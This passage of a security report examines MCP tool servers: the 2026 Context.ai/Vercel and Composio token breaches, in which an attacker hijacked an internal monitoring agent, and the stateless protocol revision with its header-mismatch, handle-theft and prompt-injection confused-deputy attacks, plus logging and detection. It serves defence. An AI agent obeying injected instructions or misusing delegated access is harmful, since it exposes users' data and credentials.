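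The fixes support Anthropic's point that developers can solve such problems without a change to the protocol. Google added checks on the destination of each request, and Weaviate restricted its settings to Google's own addresses. But JPMorgan's server shows why OX wants safer defaults. It had two tools that fetched documents, and the developers limited one to approved sites but let the other fetch any address. They introduced this flaw when they adapted the server from an Amazon project, which never fetched addresses supplied by callers. A shared function that blocked internal addresses by default could have protected both tools.

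Kraishan and Padilla also both recommend that MCP's software tools require authentication unless a developer explicitly turns it off, because much of what they found came from servers that were open by default. This change would not protect servers already online. In October, five MCP servers of the US federal government, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings, according to Mohiuddin.

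## April and May 2026: the Context.ai and Composio breaches

In two breaches in spring 2026, attackers took OAuth tokens that people had granted so that AI agents could act for them. One breach started with malware at the AI company Context.ai, and the other involved an internal AI agent at Composio. Neither began with the MCP server code or login requirements that the surveys had examined.

### From Context.ai to Vercel

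In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings apparently let employees grant such broad access on their own.

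Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the attack to about February 2026, when Lumma Stealer malware infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had reportedly downloaded scripts for cheating in the game Roblox. The attacker used the stolen credentials to enter Context.ai's Amazon cloud environment. Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March, hired the security company CrowdStrike, told one customer and shut the environment down. It announced only on April 19, after hearing from Vercel, that the attacker had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the environment had not canceled these tokens, and changing a password would not have either.

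The attacker used one token to take over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account and then the employee's Vercel account. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker used this access to reach internal systems and decrypt customers' environment variables, the settings that a hosted program receives when it starts. Developers often keep API keys and database passwords in these variables. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive to prevent anyone from reading it back, but this option was off by default, and the attacker read variables that customers had not marked.

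Vercel said the breach affected a limited subset of customers, found a small number of additional accounts a few days later, and closed the incident in October. One customer said that OpenAI had sent a warning on April 10, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, about a leaked API key that existed only on Vercel. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew.

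Customers who lost keys this way may never have heard of Context.ai. Vercel could have stopped the attack from reaching them by requiring an administrator to approve applications that ask for broad access to employees' accounts. *The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) cites a finding by Material Security, which sells software for managing such applications, that 45% of security teams were not actively managing them.

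### From a monitoring agent to the tool sandbox

A month later, an attacker broke into Composio, whose business is storing such tokens. Composio (2026) disclosed the breach on May 21 in a bulletin that it kept updating until May 27. It describes the attack as follows:

1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, and got into an internal AI agent that monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported failing connectors.
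2. The attacker abused this agent to gain elevated access to automated systems that repair connectors.
3. The attacker registered malicious tool definitions in the environment where Composio runs its tools.
4. After gaining further privileges, the attacker could run any code in the tool sandbox.

A system that repairs connectors automatically needs permission to change them, so anyone who controls it can change what the platform runs. The agent that reports failures needs much less authority, but it was apparently connected to the repair systems closely enough for the attacker to reach them. The bulletin doesn't specify whether the attacker compromised the agent through an ordinary software flaw or through prompt injection. Either is plausible, since an agent that reads error reports may well read text that outsiders can influence.

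The malicious tool definitions also had a different effect from the poisoned descriptions of 2025. They helped the attacker run code on the platform, rather than misleading a model. A scanner that looked only for suspicious English might have missed them.

The bulletin leaves out how the attacker got from the sandbox to thousands of tokens. In the design O'Leary described in September, each container holds the credential for a single call. If Composio's sandbox already worked that way in May, the attacker must have collected tokens over many calls or reached a larger store of them. Either way, the attack was fast, since Composio told customers to check just over eight hours of GitHub activity on May 21.

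One stolen GitHub token belonged to Composio and gave access to its production code. Composio responded by obfuscating the code, starting with its login systems, and took its dashboard offline while doing this. Obfuscation may have made it harder for the attacker to use knowledge of the code to find new exploits, but it doesn't remove flaws. Composio also paused new releases and reported that the software kits its customers install were safe.

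Composio thought the attacker was probably using advanced AI, and Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, had suspected the same in April. Both pointed to the attackers' speed and their knowledge of the companies' systems. That is weak evidence, because a skilled person with good scripts and time to study the documentation could be as fast and know as much. But the suspicion was becoming common. In November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported more cases of suspected AI use at companies that serve developers.

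### Where the stolen Gmail tokens fit

Kapoor gives a different first step, in which the attacker used a Composio employee's stolen Gmail token to read the employee's mail. The monitoring agent accepted magic links, which are one-time login links sent by email instead of a password, so the attacker could request a link and use it to log in.

Kapoor's account is a reasonable reconstruction, but Composio's bulletin doesn't establish it. Composio does report that the attacker compromised employees' Gmail tokens and used magic links to enter auxiliary systems. But it reports this separately from the main sequence of events, doesn't name the monitoring agent among those systems, and adds that the attacker exploited this route from its staging system, where it tests software before release. The attacker could therefore have already been inside when they found the tokens and used them to reach more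 systems.

If the attacker got the Gmail token before breaching the monitoring agent, a stronger login for the agent might have stopped the whole attack. If the token came later, the agent had some other weakness, and better logins would have protected only the systems the attacker entered afterwards. Composio advised others to turn off magic links for auxiliary systems, which is sensible either way.

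### The scale of the breach

Composio listed 5,042 leaked connections: 5,001 for GitHub, 12 for Gmail and 29 for other services. Of the 41 outside GitHub, 19 were Composio's own test accounts. Composio doesn't explain in its bulletin why 99% were for GitHub. An attacker looking for more credentials would have had good reason to target GitHub, because code repositories often contain keys to other systems.

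Composio puts the leaked connections at about 0.3% of its active connections but doesn't give the number of active connections. Dividing one figure by the other gives an estimate:

5,042 / 0.003 ≈ 1.7 million active connections.

This total is an inference, and Composio has not published the actual number. If Composio rounded the share to the nearest tenth of a percent, the total could be from about 1.4 million to 2 million. The estimate is at least consistent with the more than one million connected accounts that Composio advertises.

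The attacker also probably had access to a cache, a temporary store for quick lookups, that held 5,241 API keys. These were evidently keys customers used to call Composio, because the bulletin discusses them with other Composio keys and the company could cancel them itself. Kapoor states that the attacker exfiltrated them, but the bulletin does not. Kapoor also adds them to the 5,001 GitHub tokens to get "10,242 doors", which mixes two kinds of credential. A GitHub token gives access to one connection, while a Composio key works for a whole project and might let a thief make calls for all of its users.

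The 0.3% figure covers only the connections that Composio confirmed as leaked, and the attacker may have been able to reach many more. Composio acknowledged in its bulletin that it did not know the impact beyond the 5,042 connections it listed, so it revoked credentials for far more than those.

### Who can cancel a credential

Three kinds of credential needed different treatment:

| Credential | Who can cancel it | What Composio did |
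|---|---|---|
| Composio's own API keys | Composio | Deleted every key created before 11 p.m. Pacific time on May 22 |
| OAuth tokens for outside services | Composio, if the service accepts its request | Revoked most of them |
| API keys for outside services | Usually the end user or the service | Revoked keys at a few services and asked others to act |

OAuth tokens are comparatively easy to cancel in bulk, because many services have a web address where an application can send a token to be revoked. Composio did this for about 100 services, including a few that let it cancel API keys. It reported that less than 5% of connections could not be revoked, apparently not counting most API keys. Even 1% of 1.7 million connections would be 17,000.

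Some of the exceptions involved Google. If a company's administrator had approved an application for the whole company, Google could refuse Composio's request to revoke a token even though the token still worked. The administrator then had to remove the application by hand.

According to Composio's *Changelog*, some services let an application revoke an access token but not the refresh token that renews it, so a thief with both could get a new access token. The changelog introduces a revocation function whose reply lists the tokens it canceled. Developers have to call it before they delete a connection, because deletion alone may leave the tokens working.

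API keys for outside services were harder to revoke. A user typically creates such a key on the service's website and pastes it into a form. Whoever holds the key can use the service but often can't revoke the key, and services have no common way to accept revocation requests. Composio could revoke keys at only six companies, including Vercel, Cloudflare and Buildkite.

The people who had created the other keys were often customers of Composio's customers, so Composio had no direct way to reach them. It contacted more than 50 services, including OpenAI, Notion, Shopify and Datadog, so that they could find and cancel exposed keys. A service can cancel a key without the user's help, but it has to work out which keys are affected, and canceling one may break anything else the user runs with it.

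Some keys probably stayed valid for a long time. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Composio's users had the advantage of an explicit warning, though it may not have reached all of them.

### What customers experienced

Hyperagent, an AI agent company that relied on Composio, describes the breach in *Composio Security Incident* (2026). Late on May 21, Composio indicated that the breach affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of Hyperagent's customers, and Hyperagent notified those customers the next day. On May 23, Hyperagent found unusual activity involving its own Composio account. By then Composio could not rule out that the attacker had reached other tokens, so Hyperagent turned off every integration that used Composio.

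The company built a page that showed Hyperagent's users which services they had connected and how, and recommended that they log in to each one, remove Composio's access and check recent activity. For services connected with an API key, users had to delete the old key and create a new one.

People could easily have been unsure which keys still worked. Composio had revoked API keys for Vercel by 9:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 24, but didn't add this to its bulletin until 12:53 p.m., according to its update log. Hyperagent's page, updated at noon, still gave Vercel as an example of a service whose keys neither company could cancel. A user who followed Hyperagent's advice would have been safe either way, but may have done some unnecessary work.

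According to Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation*, Composio first indicated that Hatz AI, which used the platform for a few test features, was unaffected. But late on May 23, Composio recommended that all users replace their API keys and reset every connected account. Hatz AI disabled the integrations and revoked access itself where it could. Mintlify, which makes documentation software, ended its existing Composio integrations.

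Composio's own API keys were the simplest to cancel, but canceling them caused outages. Composio first revoked the 5,241 keys from the cache and warned that this might have interrupted customers' live applications. It then told all customers to create new keys, and began deleting the old ones at 11 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday, May 23, 18 hours after first warning in the bulletin that keys might have leaked. Any application that still used an old key stopped working until someone replaced the key.

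Composio was probably right to delete all the keys, since it could not tell which were safe. Waiting for the investigation to establish which keys the attacker had would have avoided many of these outages, but it would also have given the attacker more time to use the stolen keys. The deletion mostly hurt customers whose keys had not been stolen.

As a precaution, Composio also restricted existing keys to the network addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the breach. Customers whose address had changed, or who were using a VPN, then received errors even with a valid key. They could add the new address to the permitted list or create an unrestricted key.

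### The redesign, measured against the attack

Composio later summarized its new protections as envelope encryption, hashed keys, calls that do not release the token, customer-managed encryption keys, restrictions on network addresses and outside testing. Most of them apply to the later steps of the attack, when the attacker was trying to obtain or use credentials:

| Measure | What it would have stopped | What an attacker could still do |
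|---|---|---|
| Envelope encryption | Reading tokens from a copied database | Decrypt tokens through software they control |
| Hashed API keys | Reading usable keys from the cache | Record keys as customers send them |
| Calls without releasing the token | Using a stolen Composio key to export tokens | Make calls with the stolen key |
| Encryption keys held by the customer | Decrypting that customer's tokens in Composio's sandbox | Try to send calls through the customer's own decryption program |

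Hashing is the measure that most clearly addresses a known part of the attack. Composio can check an application's key by hashing it and comparing the result with a stored hash, so it doesn't need to keep the key itself. If the cache had held only hashes, the attacker could not have recovered 5,241 working keys from them, because long random keys are impractical to guess. An earlier version of Composio's *Security* page described these keys as encrypted, which means someone with the decryption key could recover them. Composio's *Security overview* now describes them as hashed.

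Composio protects the GitHub tokens with envelope encryption, which combines project keys with a master key. It can't hash them, because it has to send the actual token to GitHub with each request. Envelope encryption limits the damage if somebody obtains the key for one project. But none of the steps in the bulletin involves copying an encrypted database. If the attacker read the tokens through code that was allowed to decrypt them, envelope encryption would not have protected them.

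The April change at Composio withheld tokens only for connections that used Composio's own OAuth applications. Customers who had registered their own applications could still retrieve their tokens until Composio closed this route for everyone after the breach. A developer who needs to make a request that Composio doesn't offer as a tool can now use its Proxy Execute function. The developer describes the request, Composio adds the token and sends the request, and the developer receives only the response.

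A thief with a stolen Composio key could still misuse the accounts behind it. Proxy Execute would allow a wide range of requests, so Composio made it a permission that customers have to turn on for a key. Withholding tokens would still make the next breach easier to clean up, because all of the thief's requests would have to go through Composio, which can log them and end the access by deleting one key. Someone who has copied 1,000 tokens can keep using each one until the service behind it revokes it.

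Customers who hold their own encryption keys get the strongest protection against the fourth step, because code running in Composio's sandbox could not decrypt their tokens. But O'Leary notes that the company has to set this up with each customer, so it probably protects only a minority of connections.

Limiting each Composio key to its customer's own network addresses would help against stolen keys, just as a list of permitted addresses could have blocked the Drift thefts. Composio published 24 addresses linked to the attacker, and a restricted key would have failed from any of them. The restriction would not have stopped code already running on Composio's machines.

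Other changes affect the first two steps. Composio now limits how many requests it accepts from each network address, which would slow down an attacker who tries many exploits, though one with dozens of addresses could spread the attempts across them. O'Leary also reports that Composio's internal services prove their identity to each other and that its build, hosting and monitoring systems share no fixed secrets. These measures could have blocked the second step if the attacker used a shared secret to get from the monitoring agent to the repair systems. They would not have helped if the agent was authorized to instruct the repair systems, because the attacker would have been using it as a confused deputy. Requiring a person's approval before an automated repair can register a new tool would be a more direct safeguard.

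*What the Composio Breach Should Change About How We Run Agents*, by Dhawani, a competitor, proposes a different fix. It argues that the breach succeeded because code in the sandbox could contact any outside address, and that blocking this traffic would have left the attacker with a foothold but no way to send anything out. The bulletin doesn't confirm that the tokens left through the sandbox. A tool platform also can't block all outside traffic, because its tools have to reach GitHub and hundreds of other services, and an attacker could hide stolen tokens in an account at one of them. Restricting each tool to the service it needs would still remove the easiest ways to send tokens out.

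Composio also hired the security company AppSecure to test the new design, and O'Leary reports that Composio fixed every critical and high-severity finding. The tests covered the web application, the developer interfaces and the software kits. O'Leary doesn't list the monitoring agent or the repair systems among the parts tested. Another firm, Latacora, now reviews the architecture of Composio's cloud environment.

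## July 2026: millions of calls a day and a protocol without sessions

After the May breach, Composio asked customers to check just over eight hours of GitHub activity. A busy tool server can receive several million calls in that time. Atlassian reports that its MCP server receives more than five million tool calls every working day, from over a million monthly users. Nearly a third of these calls are writes, in which an agent creates or changes something, such as a Jira ticket.

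Five million calls a day is about 58 per second if they are spread evenly over 24 hours, or about 174 per second if they all come within an eight-hour working day. Roughly 1.6 million of them are writes. At ten seconds per write, checking one day's writes would take about 4,400 hours, so Atlassian would need more than 550 full-time reviewers.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, which means they nearly doubled every month on average. The foundation, an industry body that organizes MCP conferences, doesn't give the number of calls, so its figures can't be used to compare ChatGPT's traffic with Atlassian's. It does report that Resend, an email service for developers, passed a million MCP calls in a month, about a fifth of what Atlassian's server handles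 in a day.

Download counts are much larger, but they don't measure tool calls. The July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) puts downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month. An automated system that rebuilds an application a hundred times a day may download a kit each time without making any tool calls. Conversely, Atlassian's million users all call a server that Atlassian runs, so heavy use of it needn't add any downloads.

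### One call, before and after

Until July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake, in which they agreed on a protocol version and on the features each supported. The handshake was mandatory, but the server could then choose whether to issue a session ID for the client to attach to every later request (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*).

With a session, the calendar request from the meeting example looked like this, leaving out the access token and some routine headers:

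```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
Mcp-Session-Id: 7c41-e09b-52da

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_events",
    "arguments": {
      "start": "2026-12-07T15:00",
      "end": "2026-12-07T16:00"
    }
  }
}
```

The specification of July 28, 2026 removed the handshake and the session ID. The same request now has this form:

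```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: list_events
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_events",
    "arguments": {
      "start": "2026-12-07T15:00",
      "end": "2026-12-07T16:00"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
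      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "MeetingHelper",
        "version": "3.1"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Each request's `_meta` field carries the information that the client and server used to exchange in the handshake. It must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The client's name is recommended but optional.

Clients had never handled sessions consistently. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reports that ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one until the user closed the program. A server that stored one shopping cart per session would lose the cart after a single call from ChatGPT, and with most desktop applications it would put items from different conversations in the same cart. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers, 90%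 had no code of their own that referred to the session ID.

### Requests that any machine can answer

A company with heavy traffic runs copies of its server on several machines, and a load balancer distributes the requests among them. If the server kept session data, the load balancer had to send each client back to the same machine, or all the machines had to share a store of sessions. Now any machine can answer any request, so the company can add machines as traffic grows.

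Without sessions, the server has to establish who is calling on every request. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the specification's base page, forbids servers from inferring a client's identity from earlier requests on the same connection. The 2025 authorization rules already required a token with each request, but 0.5% of the servers in Alexander's sample had tied security data to the session, and their developers now have to rewrite that code.

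The client's name in `_meta` can't replace the token, because the client supplies it and nobody verifies it. A server that gave extra permissions to a particular assistant would also give them to any program that used the assistant's name. The specification advises against using the name for security decisions.

Lost replies can also cause duplicate writes. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official changelog, specifies that if the connection breaks before the result arrives, the client must send the request again with a new ID. If the server had already created a ticket, the second request may create another. At 1.6 million writes a day, even one duplicate per 100,000 writes would produce 16 a day. A developer can prevent this by splitting the action into two calls, one that creates a draft and one that submits it. If the client repeats the submission, the server can then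 see that the draft has already been submitted.

Sometimes a tool needs an answer from the user partway through a call, such as whether to delete three files. The server used to hold a connection open for the answer. Now it returns the question with a block of data called `requestState`, which records where the call stopped. The client repeats the original call with the answer and the block attached, and any of the server's machines can continue from there.

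The block passes through the client, so whoever controls the client could change which files it lists. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the specification requires servers to treat the block as attacker-controlled and protect its integrity. A server can sign the block cryptographically, and the signature no longer matches if anyone changes the data. The signed data should also include the user and an expiry time, or somebody could reuse a genuine block in another user's request or long after the user agreed.

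### Tool names in the headers

HTTP headers are short labeled lines that come before the body of a request. A gateway can now limit use of a particular tool by reading two of them, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. A server can also mark certain arguments, such as a region or a customer's ID, for clients to copy into headers. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026) gives the example of a platform that uses the customer's ID to send each request to that customer's own machines.

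The tool's name now appears in both the header and the body of a request, and the two may not match. Suppose a company's gateway lets an agent search projects but not delete them. An attacker sends a request whose header names the search tool and whose body names the deletion tool. The gateway reads the header and lets the request through, and the server reads the body and deletes the project. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the page on remote connections, therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two names and reject the request if they differ.

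This protection doesn't cover older versions of the protocol, which will be in use for some time. The official TypeScript kit uses the new version only if a developer turns it on, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. The database company pgEdge documents that its MCP server compares headers with the body only for requests in the new format. An attacker could put a misleading tool name in the header of an old-format request, and that server would ignore the header. Under the specification, gateways that rely on these headers should first check the protocol version and reject requests that give an old version or none.

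Clients must encode any name that contains characters a header can't carry, and the specification requires gateways that inspect these names to decode them. A gateway also has to do this before applying its rules. Otherwise, a rule that blocks the plain text `delete_project` would miss the encoded form, although the server would decode it and find that it matched the body. A list of permitted tools is safer here than a list of forbidden ones, because an encoded name wouldn't match any permitted tool.

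Even an accurate header usually contains little besides the tool's name. In the 2025 attack that redirected a user's email, the header would have named the ordinary mail tool, and only the body would have contained the attacker's address.

### Cached tool lists

A client can now keep a server's tool list and reuse it, which matters most when one agent starts many others. Alexander explains that each subagent previously had to request the list from every server again. With 20 subagents and ten servers, that meant 200 requests before any work began. Sharing one copy of each list among the subagents reduces this to ten requests.

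Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to give each list a lifetime and a scope. The lifetime is how long the client may treat the list as fresh, for example five minutes. The scope is public if anyone may receive the stored copy, or private if the copy may be used only for requests with the same authorization.

A stored tool list can be out of date. pgEdge's server sets a lifetime of 24 hours because its list doesn't change while the server is running. If an operator with the same setting removed a deletion tool at noon by installing a new version, some agents might still try to use that tool the next morning. Leaving a tool off the list is therefore not enough to withdraw someone's access, so the server has to check permission when the call arrives. A rug pull also takes longer to reach clients that have stored the old description, but once the operator removes the poisoned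 text, the correction is delayed too. A server can announce a change before the stored list expires, but only to clients that have subscribed to such announcements.

The wrong scope can cause a leak. If a server adds tools named after a customer's internal projects and marks the list as public, a gateway that serves several customers may store the list and give it to all of them. The same rules cover some documents that a server offers for reading, where a mistake could be much more serious. Such a leak would resemble the Asana leak, but the server's logs would not show it because the later requests would not reach the server.

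The specification forbids sharing private results between access tokens or relying on the scope label alone to protect data. An earlier proposal from Model Context Protocol treated a result without a label as public, but the final version makes the label mandatory. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* says the official Python kit marks everything as private with a lifetime of zero by default, so a developer has to choose to share a result.

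### Handles in place of sessions

Many tasks still take several calls. To send an email with an attachment, an agent might call `create_draft`, then `attach_file`, then `send_draft`. The first call returns a handle, a string that identifies the draft, and the model includes it as an ordinary argument in the next two. MCP has no special field for handles. Alexander describes handles as a tool design pattern that GitHub and Notion already used for pull requests and pages.

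Handles are more flexible than sessions. Several subagents can fill one shopping cart while each controls its own browser, because the cart and the browsers have separate handles. A handle also stays in the conversation's transcript, so the agent can resume the work after a restart.

Anyone who sees the transcript can copy the handle from it. If an employee pastes a conversation into a support ticket, a stranger who reads it might send the draft's handle to the mail server with their own valid token. A server that checks only that the token is valid and the draft exists would let the stranger read or send the draft.

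The Model Context Protocol security guide states that servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends that servers store each handle with the user it belongs to, as identified by the verified token, and reject the handle if anyone else presents it. It also recommends random handles that expire. If drafts were numbered in order, someone with draft 48,213 could try 48,212.

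A server with no login can't check ownership, so the handle is the only protection. Alexander recommends making handles from at least 128 random bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possibilities, too many to guess. Someone could still read a handle in a pasted transcript, so handles should also expire quickly.

### Warnings from outside the project

Several commentators have said the new version enables new attacks. Most of their warnings are about servers that skip the checks above, but some go further.

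In a June 2026 analysis, published before the final specification, the internet infrastructure company Akamai warned that attackers could add entries to `_meta` to gain privileges. This would work only if a server took a caller's permissions from data the caller had written. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarizes the analysis and also reports that the new version makes OAuth 2.1 mandatory. But the final text only recommends that remote servers follow the authorization rules, so a server with no login can still comply.

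Akamai's warning about secrets in headers is more useful. If a developer marks an argument such as a patient number to be copied into a header, clients must copy it. Load balancers and monitoring systems often log headers, so the number may end up in the logs of every system the request passes through.

Akamai also described "hit-and-run" abuse of long-running tasks. An optional extension lets a server reply to a call with a task handle and continue working after the client disconnects. An attacker can start hundreds of compute-heavy reports and disconnect. According to the release candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the project removed the request that listed a client's tasks because it couldn't safely restrict the list to the right caller without sessions. Operators therefore need their own record of who started each task and a limit on how many tasks each customer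 can run at once.

Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, is right that handles are more exposed than session IDs, since handles enter the conversation and session IDs never did. Pik also argues that stolen handles are more dangerous because the protocol tied sessions to users, but in practice it often didn't. Alexander notes that the official Python kit matched requests to sessions by ID alone, so any other logged-in user with a leaked ID could take over the session.

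A gateway that reads request bodies can see a handle when the agent uses it on a remote server, because the handle is an argument in the body. Pik also argues that gateways can't see handles, which is true only while a handle stays in the conversation. Pik's employer, Backslash Security, sells software that monitors employees' computers.

In September, Kale (2026) warned in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an attacker could use prompt injection to plant a handle as well as steal one. Checking ownership stops much of this, but an attacker can share a document with an employee and then send a message telling the employee's agent to save its meeting notes there. The employee is allowed to edit the document, so the server accepts the handle and the attacker reads the notes. This is another confused deputy attack, and no check on the handle will detect it.

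All three also discuss MCP Apps, an optional extension that lets a server display an interactive web page inside the host. Pik's example is a page that imitates a code editor's login prompt to collect a password. The host isolates the page from the rest of the application and puts actions in the page through the same consent process as ordinary tool calls, but these measures don't stop a user from typing a password into a convincing form.

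### Who can record what

Each party sees only part of what happens in a tool call:

| Party | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI application | The user's request, the tool descriptions and results the model read, approvals, and calls to every attached server | What a server does internally, and calls that other applications or thieves make with the same account |
| Gateway | The account, tool, time and size of each call, plus arguments and results if it reads bodies | The conversation, local servers, and traffic that goes around it |
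| Tool server | The verified user, the arguments, the result, its handles and its own requests to other services | The user's request, and text the model read from other servers |
| Underlying service | The data read or changed, the credential used and the address of the tool server | The agent and the conversation, and often the user, if the tool server uses one shared account |

The AI application has the most information about why a call happened, but it may belong to a different company from the server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a dashboard where developers of listed connectors can see figures on errors, delays and usage. These figures help a developer find a broken tool, but they wouldn't show an investigator what a user had asked for.

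A company's count of its MCP connections and servers depends on where it looks. *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) describes an organization that saw 122 MCP connections in one Microsoft administration page and five MCP servers in two others. The first page listed the connectors available to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the others listed servers that Microsoft's security software had detected. Microsoft's network logging can find more remote servers, but only after decrypting the traffic, and it misses local servers.

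### Joining the records without a session ID

An investigator cannot rely on the `id` in each request to join these records, because the specification requires only that a client not reuse an ID while it is still waiting for a reply. Many clients count up from one, so a busy server may log thousands of requests an hour with the ID 2.

The closest thing to a common label is a trace identifier. The July specification reserves a `traceparent` field in `_meta`, whose format comes from an existing web standard. It contains a long number for the whole trace and a shorter one for the current step. When the employee asks for a meeting briefing, the host can create a trace number and attach it to the calendar call and the mail search. If the mail server passes the number on to the service that stores the mail, an investigator can search all the logs for it and reconstruct the sequence.

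But the field is optional, so the sequence breaks at the first program that doesn't pass it on. The sender also chooses the value. A thief using a stolen token can leave the field out or copy an identifier from somebody else's request. Trace identifiers are therefore good for reconstructing what an honest host did, but poor evidence of who made a call.

Tokens are more reliable evidence of the account. Alexander recommends that servers that grouped their logs by session use the authenticated user instead, or a separate identifier for each request. The log should record the account and client rather than the token, because a thief could use the token and it may expire within an hour. However, if one employee has three assistants working at once, grouping by account will mix their calls together.

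Under the rule against token passthrough, the underlying service never sees the employee's original token, so the server has to record which incoming call caused each outgoing call. Without that record or a trace number, an investigator has to match the two logs by time, which is unreliable when 58 calls arrive every second.

A handle links calls about the same object, even if they are days apart or come from different conversations. It could show that one agent created a draft on Monday and another sent it on Thursday. If the server has no login, the handle works like a password, so the log should contain a hash of the handle instead.

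In the meeting example, the trace number would link the stranger's invitation to the mail search that followed, the account would identify the employee, and a draft's handle would link the attachment to the sent message. A company with logs from both the host and the mail server can also look for calls that appear only in the server's log. If the host's log is complete, someone else made those calls.

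Losing the session ID has probably hindered investigators less than it might seem. ChatGPT's sessions lasted for one call, so grouping calls by session put each one in its own group.

### Rate limits and legitimate bursts

A rate limit caps how many calls a server accepts in a given time, which contains some of the damage even when nobody has recognized an attack. Operators can count calls in several ways:

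| Calls counted for each | What the limit contains | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A thief with one stolen token, or an agent stuck in a loop | Obtain several tokens for the same user |
| User | All of one person's agents together | Use several accounts |
| Tool | Heavy use of an expensive or dangerous tool | Spread the work over other tools |
| Customer | One company using capacity that others need | Open accounts as several customers |

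These limits work best together. With only a limit per customer, one employee's faulty agent could use up the whole company's allowance. The new headers reduce the computation needed to count calls by tool, provided the gateway checks the version and the server compares the header with the body.

Enforcing rate limits still requires shared data, even without sessions. If a server runs on ten machines and each separately allows a user 100 calls a minute, the load balancer may spread that user's requests evenly enough to let 1,000 through each minute. Either the machines need a shared counter or the gateway has to count the calls.

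Setting the limit is difficult because legitimate agents often send calls in bursts. Atlassian's figures average about five calls per monthly user per working day, and more for users active on a given day. But a single request can lead to several calls within seconds, as in the meeting example, and an agent that starts 20 subagents, each making five calls, produces 100 calls almost at once. Clients also retry after an outage, and a tool that requires confirmation receives the same call twice. If thousands of clients stored a tool list at the same moment, they could all request a new one when it expired. The specification therefore requires clients that refresh lists on a schedule to vary their timing.

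A common solution is to give each user an allowance of *B* calls that refills at *r* calls per second. The most calls a user can make in *t* seconds is then

*B* + *rt*.

An allowance of 100 calls that refills by one every two seconds lets all 20 subagents proceed immediately, but it also permits 43,300 calls over a full day. A thief who made one call every two seconds would never reach the limit, so an operator might add a daily cap or a smaller allowance for writes than for reads.

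The number of calls can also be a poor measure of harm. In the Drift breach, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases with a single bulk job. A limit on calls would not have stopped this, but a limit on records returned might have. Cost needs a separate limit. If each call used a paid service at two cents, one user's 43,300 daily calls would cost $866, and a long-running task could cost far more than an ordinary call.

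## 2026: recognizing an attack in tool-call traffic

In the meeting example, the stranger who wants one contract needs only two or three tool calls, too few to reach any practical rate limit. To catch an attack that small, software has to judge the calls themselves, about 58 a second on a server as busy as Atlassian's.

### Four kinds of detector

Fixed rules compare a call with patterns written in advance, such as the format of a private key or a fragment of SQL in an argument. *MCP-Guard* (2025) describes a filter for MCP traffic whose first stage consists of such rules and takes 1.79 milliseconds per item. At that speed, one machine could check five million calls one after another in about two and a half hours. The rule for SQL injection had a recall of 96.7%, and some others did better. But the whole stage had a recall of only 38.9%, probably because the full test included attacks that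 no rule covered.

The same stage had a precision of 97.7%, but that figure depends on the share of attacks in the test data. The published accuracy, recall and precision imply that about 41% of the test items were attacks and that the rules flagged about 0.65% of the harmless ones. If one call in 100,000 were an attack, these rules would raise about 1,660 false alarms for every attack they caught.

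Anomaly detection learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. It needs no examples of attacks, and it can often work from counts, times and sizes without reading message contents. It might flag an account that usually reads ten files a day and suddenly reads 4,000. But agents choose their steps as they go, so their normal behavior varies widely. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional log analysis can find abnormal patterns in a system's records but is inadequate for failures specific to agents, such as a model that plans the wrong steps. Counts may also miss an agent that emails a contract to a stranger, because it may use its usual tools the usual number of times.

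A trained classifier learns from labeled examples of both attacks and harmless traffic. The kind that needs the least computation is a probe, a small model that reads the activations of the language model it monitors, the internal numbers that the language model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on one of Google's Gemma models would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model would need about eight billion, over 20,000 times as many. But only the company that runs the model can read its activations, so a gateway or tool server can't use a probe on its callers' models.

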